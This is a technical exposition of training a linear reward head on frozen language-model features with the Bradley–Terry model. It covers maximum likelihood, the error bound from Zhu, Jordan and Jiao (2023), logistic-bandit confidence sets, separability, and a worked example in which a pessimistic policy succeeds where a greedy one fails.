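# Linear reward heads on frozen language-model features in Bradley–Terry preference learning

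## How a frozen language model becomes a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the more people like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then use it to train a language model towards responses with high reward. The reward model is normally a language model too, with a small extra layer on top, and developers usually train all of it on the comparisons. In the frozen version, they train only the extra layer and leave the language model unchanged. Training is then logistic regression, an old problem about which statisticians can prove a good deal.

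### Comparisons and their likelihood

An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₀, and picks the better one. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians. Annotators also disagree with each other, so a model of their choices has to be probabilistic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

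The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and whose best-known use is ranking sports teams. Each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = eʳ, and dividing top and bottom by the first strength gives

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

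The function σ is the sigmoid. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions about annotators behind this formula. Each response has a fixed utility given its prompt. Each annotator adds a personal bias to both utilities and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for every prompt and pair. This last assumption is strong because it requires the bias differences to vary as much for poems as for arithmetic. It also sets the unit of reward, so a gap of 1 always means that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-reward response. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's older model.

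Given n comparisons, write y_w for the response the annotator preferred and y_l for the other. The log-likelihood of a reward function r is the sum over the dataset of

log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and the maximum likelihood estimate is the r, within whatever class the analyst allows, that makes this sum largest. Programmers usually minimize its negative. For one pair that loss is log 2, about 0.693, when the two rewards tie. It falls towards zero as the preferred response pulls ahead and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the ordering is wrong.

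Sun and colleagues explain why reward modeling cannot estimate a separate score for each response, as one does for sports teams. Estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of competing language models, has enough, with 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Separate scores also provide no way to score a response that nobody has compared. Both problems can be addressed by making each score a linear combination of known covariates of the item, as Springall did in 1973. For text, a language model can supply the covariates.

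### The parts of a reward model

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of d numbers at each position, the hidden state. When the model writes, a final layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, a developer removes that final layer and attaches a linear layer with a single output. The prompt and response go in together. The hidden state at the last token comes out, and since the network reads from left to right, this is the one position whose hidden state can reflect the entire text. The new layer, or head, takes a weighted sum of its coordinates:

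r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y).

Here the feature map φ takes the text to the last hidden state, and θ is the vector of the head's d weights. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a small linear head like this as the default design, and the head is one line in the accompanying code. Liu and colleagues list d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A head on LLaMA 7B thus adds 4,096 weights to a network of about seven billion.

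In ordinary practice, developers also train the language model's billions of parameters. The design goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which started the reward model as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding and then trained it on human choices. InstructGPT's reward model was a six-billion-parameter network with its last layer replaced. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used the same recipe at 72 billion parameters. *CRISP* (2026), which builds small reward models for cultural propriety, states that both the transformer and the head are fully fine-tuned, and Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, call this typical. Training on the comparisons therefore changes the feature map φ as well as the head.

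Some reward models are trained on top of a frozen language model. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, trained one on 8,000 preference pairs using a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model. Its head was a small neural network of about a million weights, so the reward was not linear in the frozen features. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) recommend fixed embeddings for reward-model research, largely because they require less computation. Once the embeddings are saved, the language model doesn't have to run again. A small network on 2,048-dimensional embeddings trained on 10,000 samples in 28 seconds on a CPU. Fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter model on as many samples took 79 minutes on a GPU, even with a method that updates only a small set of added weights. A linear head on the same embeddings would have 2,048 weights. Whether the small network or the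 fine-tuned model predicts preferences better depends on the task and the quality of the labels.

"Frozen" means that φ stays fixed while the head is trained, however φ was originally learned. A developer could fine-tune a reward model on one set of comparisons, freeze it, and fit a new head on another set. If the developer reused the first set to fit the new head, φ would already depend on the labels that the statistical analysis treats as new.

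### Logistic regression on feature differences

With φ fixed, the reward gap between two responses is

θᵀφ(x, y₁) − θᵀφ(x, y₀) = θᵀz, where z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀).

The feature difference z is all that the likelihood retains of a compared pair. Let s be 1 if the annotator chose y₁ and 0 if the choice was y₀. The average loss over n comparisons is

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [sᵢ log σ(θᵀzᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) log σ(−θᵀzᵢ)],

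which is the loss of logistic regression with covariates zᵢ and no intercept. (If the head has a constant term, as the one in *CRISP* does, the subtraction removes it.) Two derivatives describe its shape:

gradient: −(1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − σ(θᵀzᵢ)) zᵢ

Hessian: (1/n) Σᵢ σ(θᵀzᵢ)(1 − σ(θᵀzᵢ)) zᵢzᵢᵀ

Each term in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is a positive number times the outer product zᵢzᵢᵀ. The Hessian therefore has no negative eigenvalues, so ℓ is convex and every local minimum is global. As a result, the head's random starting point does not affect the fitted preferences. These guarantees do not hold when φ is also trained. With φ frozen, the number of unknowns is d, regardless of the size of the network that produced the features.

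The loss is convex but may not have a minimum. If some θ orders every pair in the data correctly, doubling it makes the observed choices more probable, so no finite θ minimizes the loss. Such a θ exists for any labels when there are at most d comparisons and their feature differences are linearly independent. With d at 4,096, a dataset of a few thousand pairs can easily meet this condition. The theory therefore limits the length of θ in advance.

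For example, let d = 3, and suppose the frozen model returns φ(x, y₁) = (1.0, 0.5, 2.0) and φ(x, y₀) = (0.2, 0.9, 2.0). The third coordinate is the same for both because here it depends only on the prompt. The feature difference is z = (0.8, −0.4, 0). With current weights θ = (1.0, 0.75, 0.3), the rewards are 1.975 and 1.475, so the gap is 0.5 and the Bradley–Terry probability that y₁ is preferred is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622.

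The annotator picks y₁. The loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474, and its gradient is −(1 − 0.622)z, or (−0.302, 0.151, 0). A gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to (1.302, 0.599, 0.3), which raises the gap to 0.802 and the probability of the observed choice to 0.690. If the annotator had picked y₀, the multiplier would have been 0.622 instead of 0.378, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. The weights would have moved further in the opposite direction, to about (0.502, 0.999, 0.3), and the two responses would have had almost equal probabilities of being chosen.

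### What comparisons leave undetermined

The third weight did not change in either case, and no comparison between two responses to the same prompt could change it. If we add a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt to any reward function r(x, y), linear or not, the term cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions that differ only by such a term equivalent and note that they imply the same preferences. Conversely, because the sigmoid is invertible, the preference probabilities for all pairs of responses to a prompt determine every reward difference for that prompt. Unlimited data of this kind would therefore determine the reward only up to one constant per prompt.

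The constant does not affect the choice among responses to a given prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy (a policy is a rule, such as a language model, for producing responses to prompts). However, it can affect comparisons across prompts, so a response with a reward of 2.0 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 1.4 on another.

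With a linear head, the ambiguity is narrower. Two weight vectors fit the data equally well when their difference is orthogonal to every z in the data. In the example, adding any multiple of (1, 2, 0) to θ leaves the gap unchanged, since 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. A second comparison with a different z would remove this ambiguity. The third weight would remain undetermined unless annotators also compared responses across prompts, which Sun, Shen and Ton see no reason in principle to avoid.

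### The assumptions of the theory

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) brought this regression into the theory of RLHF in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They take φ to be known and fixed, and say that for a language model it usually comes from removing the last layer of the pretrained network. In a footnote, they acknowledge that InstructGPT could train φ further during reward learning, and say they hold it fixed to keep the analysis simple. They add in their conclusion that φ "may change slowly" in practical fine-tuning, and leave open how to build valid confidence bounds when it does. Their theorems, including an error bound that grows with d and not with the size of the network, therefore apply only to the head, and it would be a stretch to call them theorems about InstructGPT's reward model.

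The other large assumption is realizability, which means that some weight vector θ* makes θ*ᵀφ(x, y) exactly equal to the true reward for every prompt and response. This assumption concerns the embedding, while Bradley–Terry concerns how annotators err, and either can fail without the other. Zhu and colleagues also bound the lengths of θ* and of the features, and require the weights to sum to zero so that the data can identify θ*. The zero-sum condition works when every response has its own coordinate. With an embedding, the data cannot identify the component of θ* in any direction orthogonal to all the feature differences, and such directions may be unrelated to the sum of the weights. More recent theory often makes the same realizability assumption. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) assume access to the true rewards instead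 of comparisons, but they also fix φ and assume that the true reward is linear in it.

To keep track of which directions the comparisons have tested, the theory uses the data covariance, the average of the outer products of the feature differences:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

If θ changes by a vector v, then vᵀΣ_D v is the average squared change in the reward gap over the compared pairs. Adding a second comparison, with z = (0.2, 0.6, 0), to the toy dataset gives Σ_D the rows (0.34, −0.10, 0), (−0.10, 0.26, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Raising the first weight by 1 then produces a mean squared change of 0.34 in the reward gaps. Changing the third weight leaves both gaps the same, so the data do not constrain its value.

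A confidence set contains the weight vectors that the data have not ruled out. Zhu and colleagues center theirs on the maximum likelihood estimate and measure distance with Σ_D plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. This set is an ellipsoid, short in directions that many comparisons have tested and long in directions that few have. If the assumptions hold, it contains θ* with a probability the analyst chooses beforehand.

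Pessimism scores each policy by the lowest average reward over prompts that any weight vector in the confidence set gives it, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Each score uses the same weight vector for every prompt. Since absolute rewards have no meaning here, the method measures them from a common reference point. Suppose policy A has an estimated reward of 1.0 and a range of 0.7 to 1.3 over the confidence set, while policy B has an estimate of 1.4 and a range of −0.5 to 3.3. The maximum likelihood estimate alone would favor B, but pessimism chooses A because B's higher estimate depends on weights that the comparisons barely constrain.

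## The 2023 error bound for maximum likelihood with a linear head

For a linear head, the radius of a confidence set comes from a bound on how far the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ can lie from the true weights θ*. Zhu and colleagues prove such a bound in Lemma 3.1 of their 2023 paper. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls this kind of inequality a standard tool when the encoder is fixed and the head is linear, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies the lemma to two reward functions learned from two sets of labels on the same comparisons.

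### The lemma

The lemma assumes that φ is known, that every feature vector has length at most L, and that the true reward is exactly θ*ᵀφ(x, y), where θ* has length at most B. The analyst maximizes the likelihood only over weight vectors of length at most B. Annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, independently for each pair. The lemma treats the pairs as fixed and only the choices as random, so the pairs can come from any source.

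Write ‖v‖_M for √(vᵀMv). Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D+λI} ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and

γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

The slope of the sigmoid at t is 1/(2 + eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ). It peaks at 1/4 when t = 0 and decays roughly as e^(−|t|) on both sides. Two feature vectors of length L can point in opposite directions, so their difference can have length 2L and the reward gap can reach 2LB. The slope constant γ is the slope at that largest gap.

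The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents where the formula above has 2LB. This looks like a mistake, since the paper's proof gives 2LB, as does its theorem on rankings split into pairs. The factor of 2 matters for the size of the bound (see the numbers below).

### The proof

Let Δ = θ̂ − θ*. The loss curves upward around θ* and its slope at θ* is nearly zero, so its minimizer θ̂ can't be far from θ*.

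The curvature comes from the Hessian, in which the sigmoid's slope at θᵀzᵢ multiplies each zᵢzᵢᵀ. Every one of those slopes is at least γ, so the Hessian is at least γΣ_D in every direction. A second-order expansion then gives

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + ∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀΔ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_{Σ_D}.

(The paper leaves out the factor of one half, which C absorbs.) This step needs a reward that is linear in θ. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a similar theorem with an extra term that depends on the reward's second derivatives. That term does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

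In the gradient at the true weights θ*, each zᵢ is multiplied by the factor sᵢ − σ(θ*ᵀzᵢ). Under Bradley–Terry, σ(θ*ᵀzᵢ) is the probability that sᵢ equals 1, so this factor has mean zero, and the gradient at θ* is nonzero only because of random noise in the comparison outcomes. For example, if the weights in the earlier toy comparison were the true ones, y₁ would win with probability 0.622. The factor would then be 0.378 with probability 0.622 and −0.622 with probability 0.378, which averages to zero.

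The proof measures this noise in the norm of the inverse matrix (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹. Its expected squared length is at most 1/n times the trace of (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹Σ_D. If Σ_D has eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_d, that trace is

μ₁/(μ₁ + λ) + … + μ_d/(μ_d + λ) ≤ d.

Each direction of feature space contributes at most 1, however much the comparisons vary along it, so the d directions contribute at most d in total. The language model's billions of parameters don't add to this total because they weren't fitted to the labels. A tail inequality for quadratic forms turns the expected value into a high-probability bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared length is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

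To combine the two parts, note that θ̂ minimizes the loss over the allowed weights and that θ* is one of them, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*). Substituting this into the expansion leaves

(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_{Σ_D} ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{(Σ_D+λI)⁻¹} · ‖Δ‖_{Σ_D+λI}.

Adding (γ/2)λ‖Δ‖² to both sides makes the norm ‖Δ‖_{Σ_D+λI} appear on both. The added term is at most 2γλB², because θ̂ and θ* both have length at most B and so lie at most 2B apart. The result is a quadratic inequality in this norm, and solving it gives the lemma. The factor 1/γ comes from dividing the noise by the curvature. Stopping the optimizer slightly short of the minimum has little effect on the bound, because the excess loss is simply added to the right-hand side.

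### Error on the compared pairs

The lemma bounds ‖Δ‖_{Σ_D}. Because Σ_D averages squared changes in the reward gaps, this norm is the root-mean-square error in reward gaps over the pairs that annotators compared.

The bound is useless in a direction that no comparison has tested. Let v be a unit vector with Σ_D v = 0, such as the third coordinate direction in the toy example. The lemma then limits vᵀΔ only through λ, and this limit never drops below a fixed multiple of B, however large n becomes. The restriction on the length of θ already implies a comparable limit. The bound is nearly as weak in directions that the comparisons barely test. If v instead has eigenvalue 0.0001 under Σ_D, the error along v can be 100 times the root-mean-square error on the dataset. Pessimistic policy choice is used because a policy may exploit such directions.

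Embeddings often make Σ_D singular, and adding λI makes the matrix invertible, which the theory later requires. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the square root equal.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose an embedding has d = 2,048, the dataset has n = 40,000 comparisons, and reward gaps lie within ±4, so that 2LB = 4. Suppose also that C = 1, λ is negligible, and δ = 0.05, which makes log(1/δ) about 3, small enough to ignore next to d. Then √(d/n) ≈ 0.23 and 1/γ = 2 + e⁴ + e⁻⁴ ≈ 57, so the bound on the root-mean-square error is about 13. This bound is vacuous because the true and estimated gaps both lie between −4 and 4, so the error cannot exceed 8.

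Setting C = 1 is reasonable. Tracking the constants through the proof gives a value close to 1 when d is large and λ is small, because the factor of one half in the expansion cancels with the factor that comes from each noise term ranging over an interval of length 1. With the printed γ, the same calculation would give 1/γ ≈ 9.5 and a bound of about 2.2, which looks informative but isn't justified.

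The table repeats the calculation for other reward ranges, with d and n unchanged. The last column is the number of comparisons that would bring the bound down to 1.

| Largest reward gap | Preference probability at that gap | 1/γ | Bound | Largest possible error | Comparisons for a bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 1.2 | 2 | 53,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 2.2 | 4 | 186,000 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 13 | 8 | 6.6 million |
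| 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 92 | 12 | 337 million |

A reward gap of 4 means that about one annotator in 55 prefers the worse response, which is plausible when one answer is correct and the other is nonsense. Even with the most favorable reward range, the bound exceeds the largest possible error until there are about five comparisons per coordinate.

The bound's scaling is still useful. Quadrupling the number of comparisons n halves the first term, and doubling the embedding width d doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee. Zhu and colleagues state that a lower-bound argument shows the rate to be optimal. This claim covers the dependence on d and n, but not on γ.

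Classical large-sample theory shows how loose the lemma's bound is. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) recall in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that, when n is large and the model is correct, the expected log loss of θ̂ on new data exceeds that of θ* by about d/(2n), which does not depend on γ. In the example this excess is 0.026, while a model that assigns probability 1/2 to every pair has a loss of 0.693. Converting 0.026 into an error in reward gaps involves dividing by the sigmoid's slope at the pairs in the dataset. The root-mean-square error is about 0.45 if all the pairs are near-ties and about 1.7 if they all have gaps of 4. Both are far below the lemma's bound of 13.

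The proof is loose because it combines the curvature of the worst pair, which has a gap of 4, with the noise of a tie. The variance of a yes-or-no label at gap t is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is also the slope of σ at t. A pair that 98% of annotators judge alike therefore contributes little curvature, but its label also has almost no noise.

### Confidence sets that use the local slope

Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) used this fact before the lemma appeared, in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*. In a logistic bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses an action with feature vector x and receives a reward of 1 with probability σ(θ*ᵀx), or 0 otherwise. The likelihood is the same as for the linear head, with x in place of z. Faury and colleagues write 1/γ as κ and point out that it is large in ordinary applications. For example, if one advertisement in a thousand gets a click,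 κ is about 1,000.

Earlier confidence sets for this problem were ellipsoids with a radius proportional to κ. Faury and colleagues replace the unweighted sum of outer products with

H(θ) = Σₛ σ′(θᵀxₛ) xₛxₛᵀ + λI,

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. They measure the distance from θ̂ to a candidate θ with H(θ), so each observation counts according to the slope that the candidate itself implies. The resulting set is not an ellipsoid, because the yardstick changes from one candidate to the next. Its radius grows as √(d log t) after t observations and contains no κ. To prove this, they needed a new tail inequality that uses the actual variance of each label in place of an upper limit.

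For the linear head, H(θ) is at least γnΣ_D, so converting the bound back to the Σ_D norm multiplies it by √(1/γ). In the example, this factor is 7.5 instead of 57. However, in the paper's simplified form of the set, the radius also has a factor of 1 + 2S, where S is the largest length of θ once the features have been scaled to length 1. Here S is 4, so this factor is 9 and the product is 68, which is no improvement on 57. At a range of 8, the product is about 930, compared with about 2,980 for 1/γ. Halving the exponent therefore helps only when preferences are very lopsided.

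Later work reduces these factors, often by using self-concordance, a limit on how fast the slope can change. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) uses the fact that if two gaps differ by u, their slopes differ by a factor of at most eᵘ. Once all the candidates in a confidence set agree to within 1 on every gap, their slopes agree to within a factor of 2.7, and the worst-case constant is no longer needed. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) has the learner explore until the set is that small. The length of this phase is proportional to κ, with a leading constant of 336², or about 113,000, so the exponential factor now appears in the number of observations required before the error bound applies rather than in the bound itself.

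Another approach builds the confidence set from the likelihood by keeping every θ whose loss is within a threshold of the minimum. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) does this for logistic models and reports tighter sets in simulations. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) extends the method to any generalized linear model with a Lipschitz loss and centers the set on the length-constrained estimate. The set is wide in directions where the loss is flat, and it is convex because the loss is convex.

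In *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020) prove that over a long horizon of T rounds, regret grows as d√(T/κ*), where κ* is the inverse slope of the sigmoid at the best action, and they prove a matching lower bound. A flatter sigmoid therefore makes the long-run problem easier, because regret there is lost probability of success, and where the sigmoid is flat, even a large error in θᵀx changes that probability little. RLHF theory usually measures loss in units of reward, so this benefit does not carry over to reward models, though the confidence sets do.

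Chardon and colleagues find that some exponential dependence on the length of θ*, now written B, is unavoidable if the features are assumed only to be sub-Gaussian (roughly, to have no heavy tails). They compare two earlier bounds on excess log loss. One holds for any sub-Gaussian features and has the form e^(cB)d/n, where c is a constant. The other requires Gaussian features and replaces the exponential with B³. Gaussian features help because some observations fall near the decision boundary however long θ* is, and these are informative about the length of θ*. Close calls play the same role in a preference dataset if there are enough of them, but the lemma's assumptions don't ensure that there are.

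### Removing the reward range by changing the comparisons

If the data lack pairs of responses with similar rewards, one remedy is to collect them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential to the sigmoid's slope. The error in a reward is roughly the error in a preference probability divided by that slope at the reward gap between the two responses, and the slope is tiny when one response is much better than the other.

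*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example showing that the difficulty is more than an artifact of proofs. Three responses have rewards 0, R and R − 2. With R = 8, the best response beats the worst 99.97% of the time, and the second best beats it 99.75% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons each against the worst response, the top two would lose about 0.3 and 2.5 times on average, so it is hard to tell them apart this way. Compared directly, the best beats the second best 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are usually enough to show which is better. Li and Yan prove that a method that always draws one of the two responses in each comparison from a poor reference policy can, with probability at least 1/64, remain suboptimal for a number of rounds exponential in R.

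The algorithm of Chen and colleagues draws the second response from a policy that it periodically replaces with a better one. As long as the first response is at most 1 unit better than the second, they can convert probability errors into reward errors with a factor of 20R instead of eᴿ. About R rounds of replacement are enough, and the total number of comparisons needed to find a policy within ε of the best grows as dR⁷/ε². Ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than the lemma's 1/γ² when R is between about 1.8 and 6.6, and smaller at wider ranges. At R = 4, R⁷ is 16,384 and 1/γ² is about 3,200. The main theorem also assumes that the preference probability is linear in features of the prompt and both responses, unlike a model with a linear reward inside a sigmoid, although an appendix covers more general classes.

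The regret of Li and Yan's own method is polynomial in every parameter. Their theorem treats each response as a separate action with no shared features, and its bound grows with the square of the number of actions, so it cannot be applied directly to text.

Both methods need an annotator who can answer new questions. With a fixed dataset, the analyst cannot choose the reward gaps, and error bounds for that setting still include the full worst-case factor. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, from April 2026, combines Lemma 3.1 with a worst-case lower bound on the slope and allows feature differences of length up to 2.

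### When the data are separable

The lemma's estimate always exists because its length can't exceed B. Without that limit, it can diverge, for example when some θ orders every pair correctly. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) let d and n grow in proportion, with Gaussian features, and found a sharp threshold for d/n. The probability that a finite estimate exists approaches 1 when d/n is below the threshold and 0 when it is above.

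The threshold is 1/2 when the labels are coin flips, and it falls towards 0 as preferences become stronger, because the labels then agree more often with the ordering given by θ*. The threshold is the same with or without an intercept, so it applies to the reward head. In simulations with 4,000 observations, the transition occurred almost exactly at the predicted threshold. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from Gaussian to elliptical distributions.

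For a head on 4,096 coordinates trained on 8,000 comparisons, the ratio of coordinates to comparisons is 0.512. If the feature differences were Gaussian, a linear head could almost certainly fit all 8,000 labels even if they had been chosen by coin flip. Perfect training accuracy at this size is therefore no evidence that the embedding captures preferences.

On completely separated data, the constrained estimate lies on the boundary of the allowed ball, so its length is B, a number the analyst chose. The size of its reward gaps therefore reflects that choice as much as the annotators' judgments. A penalty on ‖θ‖², which Faury and colleagues use, also makes the estimate finite, and the strength of the penalty similarly affects the size of the gaps. The lemma remains true in all these cases, but with fewer than two comparisons per coordinate, its bound is vacuous for every reward range.

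Maximum likelihood can become unreliable even before the data become separable. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) finds that when d is a sizable fraction of n, the estimated coefficients scatter around a multiple of the true ones. Chardon and colleagues call this tendency overconfidence, because the predicted probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. A reward model with this problem exaggerates the differences in reward between responses, even when it ranks them well.

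### Rankings of more than two responses

Annotators often rank K responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by assuming that the annotator picks a favorite with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks again from the rest, and so on. Zhu and colleagues analyze two estimators. One maximizes the full likelihood of the ranking. The other, which InstructGPT used, splits each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. The split estimator satisfies the same bound as Lemma 3.1, with n counting rankings, so a ranking of nine responses counts once even though it yields 36 pairs. The bound for the full likelihood is worse by a factor of up to K² and has a smaller γ, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis, since the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large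 samples. In their simulations, with three-dimensional random features and between 10 and 500 rankings, both estimators converge and the full likelihood is more accurate, by a wider margin for K = 9 than for K = 4. That advantage depends on the whole Plackett–Luce model being right, whereas the split estimator needs only the pairwise probabilities to be right.

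## A four-action example where maximum likelihood fails and pessimism works

Lemma 3.1 only weakly bounds the estimation error in directions that the comparisons barely test. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem, small enough to solve by hand, in which error in such a direction makes a greedy policy fail no matter how many comparisons there are. They show that a pessimistic policy avoids this failure.

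### One misleading comparison

There is one prompt with four possible responses, which the paper calls actions. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward after a misleading label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third feature is always zero, so its weight has no effect on any reward. The weight is included only to make the weights sum to zero, as the paper requires. The best response is a₄. a₃ has a slightly lower reward, and the other two have rewards about 1 lower.

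In n − 1 of the dataset's n comparisons, annotators compare a₁ with a₂. The feature difference is (0, 1, 0), so these labels give information about only the second weight. In the remaining comparison, an annotator compares a₂ with a₃. The feature difference is (1, 0, 0), so this label is the only evidence about the first weight, the weight that separates the good responses from the bad.

An annotator prefers a₂ to a₃ with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. When that happens, only the limit B on the length of θ keeps the first weight finite. With B = 2, as in the paper, and the second weight near its true value of 0.1, the first weight is about 1.36 instead of −1. These weights give the last column of the table. A greedy policy, which takes the response with the highest estimated reward, then picks a₁ and loses 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1.

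Further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ make the estimate of the second weight more precise but don't change the estimate of the first. The greedy policy's expected loss therefore settles near 0.27 as n grows. Theorem 3.9 gives a more conservative lower bound of 0.1 for every n > 1. Comparing a₂ with a₃ more often would help quickly. With eleven such comparisons, the chance that the majority favored a₂ would be about 5%.

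All of this is consistent with the lemma. The error in the first weight is 2.36, but only one comparison in n depends on that weight, so it contributes 2.36/√n to the root-mean-square error over the dataset. At n = 500 that is about 0.11, and the estimate would look excellent on held-out pairs of the same kind.

### The pessimistic algorithm

The algorithm starts from the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ and the data covariance Σ_D. It forms the confidence set of all θ with length at most B and

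‖θ − θ̂‖_{Σ_D+λI} ≤ f, where f = C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

so the radius f is the right-hand side of the lemma. The analyst also chooses a reference vector v in feature space. Write φ̄(π) for a policy's feature vector averaged over prompts. The algorithm gives each policy the score

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(φ̄(π) − v) − f · ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{(Σ_D+λI)⁻¹}

and returns the policy with the highest score. The first term is the estimated reward relative to v. The second is a penalty, the radius times the policy's coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the length of φ̄(π) − v measured in the inverse covariance, so it is large when the policy differs from v in a direction that the comparisons barely test.

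The formula is the minimum of θᵀ(φ̄(π) − v) over the ellipsoid. The confidence set also limits the length of θ to B, so the paper isn't quite right to equate the formula with the minimum over that set. Ignoring the limit can only lower the score, so Ĵ is still a valid lower bound, but the penalty may be larger than any error that B allows.

The example uses only the first two coordinates, where Σ_D is diagonal with entries 1/n and (n − 1)/n. It is invertible there, so λ can be zero. Let v = 0, the feature vector of a₃, and let C = 1, δ = 0.1 and d = 2. The feature differences between compared actions have length 1 and θ has length at most 2, so reward gaps in the data are at most 2, which gives 1/γ = 2 + e² + e⁻² ≈ 9.52. The radius is √(2 + 2.30) × 9.52/√n, or 19.8/√n.

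The coverage coefficients of a₁ and a₂ are about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in the radius. Their penalties stay at 19.8 for every n, far above any estimated reward they can have, so the algorithm never picks them. The coefficient of a₄ is close to 1, so its penalty is 19.8/√n. The penalty on a₃ is zero.

The data include no comparisons with a₄, but they still cover it well because the feature difference between a₄ and a₃ is the same as that between a₁ and a₂. This inference depends on the assumption that rewards are linear in the features.

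The algorithm avoids a₁ from the start, but it prefers a₄ to a₃ only once 0.1 exceeds 19.8/√n. This requires n > 197.6², or about 39,000 comparisons, all used to learn a single weight. Until then it picks a₃ and loses 0.1 in reward.

Most of that wait comes from the looseness of the lemma's bound. The standard error of the second weight is about 2/√n, so a textbook one-sided 90% confidence bound would typically exclude zero after about 660 comparisons. The figure of 39,000 would be even higher if it didn't use the gaps that occur in this dataset. With L = √2, the length of the longest feature vector (that of a₁), the slope constant printed in the lemma gives 155,000 comparisons, and the corrected constant gives about 36 million. The paper's suggested value of λ has a smaller effect. It cuts the penalty on a₁ to 2.8, which is still enough to rule a₁ out, and doubles the 39,000 to about 78,000.

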